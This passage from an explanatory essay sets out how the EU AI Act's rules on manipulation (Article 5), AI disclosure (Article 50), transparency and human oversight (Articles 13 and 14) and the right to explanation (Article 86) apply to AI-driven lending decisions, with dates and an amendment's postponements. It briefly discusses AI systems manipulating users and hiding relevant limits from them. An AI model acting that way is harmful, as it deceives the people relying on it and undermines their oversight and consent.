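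Participants who received warnings, even successful ones, reported no more awareness of the manipulation afterward than those who received none, and 80% of participants across all groups never flagged a manipulative message. So a notice may change behavior without giving people the understanding that would make their consent meaningful.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates some of these choices. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, such as the one at Nadia's bank. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of these rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

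| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | No purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | February 2, 2025 |
| Article 50 | People must be told when they are dealing with an AI, and providers must mark AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 86 | People affected by certain high-risk decisions can demand an explanation | August 2, 2026 |
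| Articles 13 and 14 | High-risk systems must be transparent to the organizations that use them and allow effective human oversight | December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The ban in Article 5 targets dark patterns more than pitfalls. Its threshold is high, and a diet app that pushes salad with an empty reason probably wouldn't meet it. Article 50 doesn't govern how much of an explanation a user sees. It took effect in August (Kowalski, 2026), though providers of generative systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output.

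Articles 13 and 14 are more directly relevant to selective disclosure. Under Article 13, the company that sells the lending system must give the bank enough information to interpret the system's output and use it properly, including the system's known limitations. Under Article 14, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its "relevant capacities and limitations", detect anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically.

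A reflection card that warns Nadia about the outdated loan limit would fit these requirements well, while hiding the limit as clutter would be hard to reconcile with them. Neither article seems to forbid hiding a genuine distraction or delaying a recommendation, and neither requires friction. A provider might try to satisfy the awareness rule with a paragraph in the manual, whether or not it reduces overreliance. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing how design and context cause the bias.

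The Act also has a rule on AI literacy, which resembles Ehsan and Riedl's proposal to train designers and users to recognize pitfalls. The July amendment softened the rule. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support it.

Article 86 protects Ahmed instead of Nadia. It entitles him to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). The bank has to provide them if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that he considers harmful to his health, safety or fundamental rights, and if no other EU law already gives him this right. The bank can leave out minor elements, but a loan limit that decided the case is surely a main one. The consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI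 decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

It is unclear whether Ahmed could use this right yet. Article 86 was not among the postponed parts of the Act, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when their rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterward. A bank with an old lending system could therefore argue that it owes Ahmed no explanation under the Act, even though his complaint is that nobody has updated the system.
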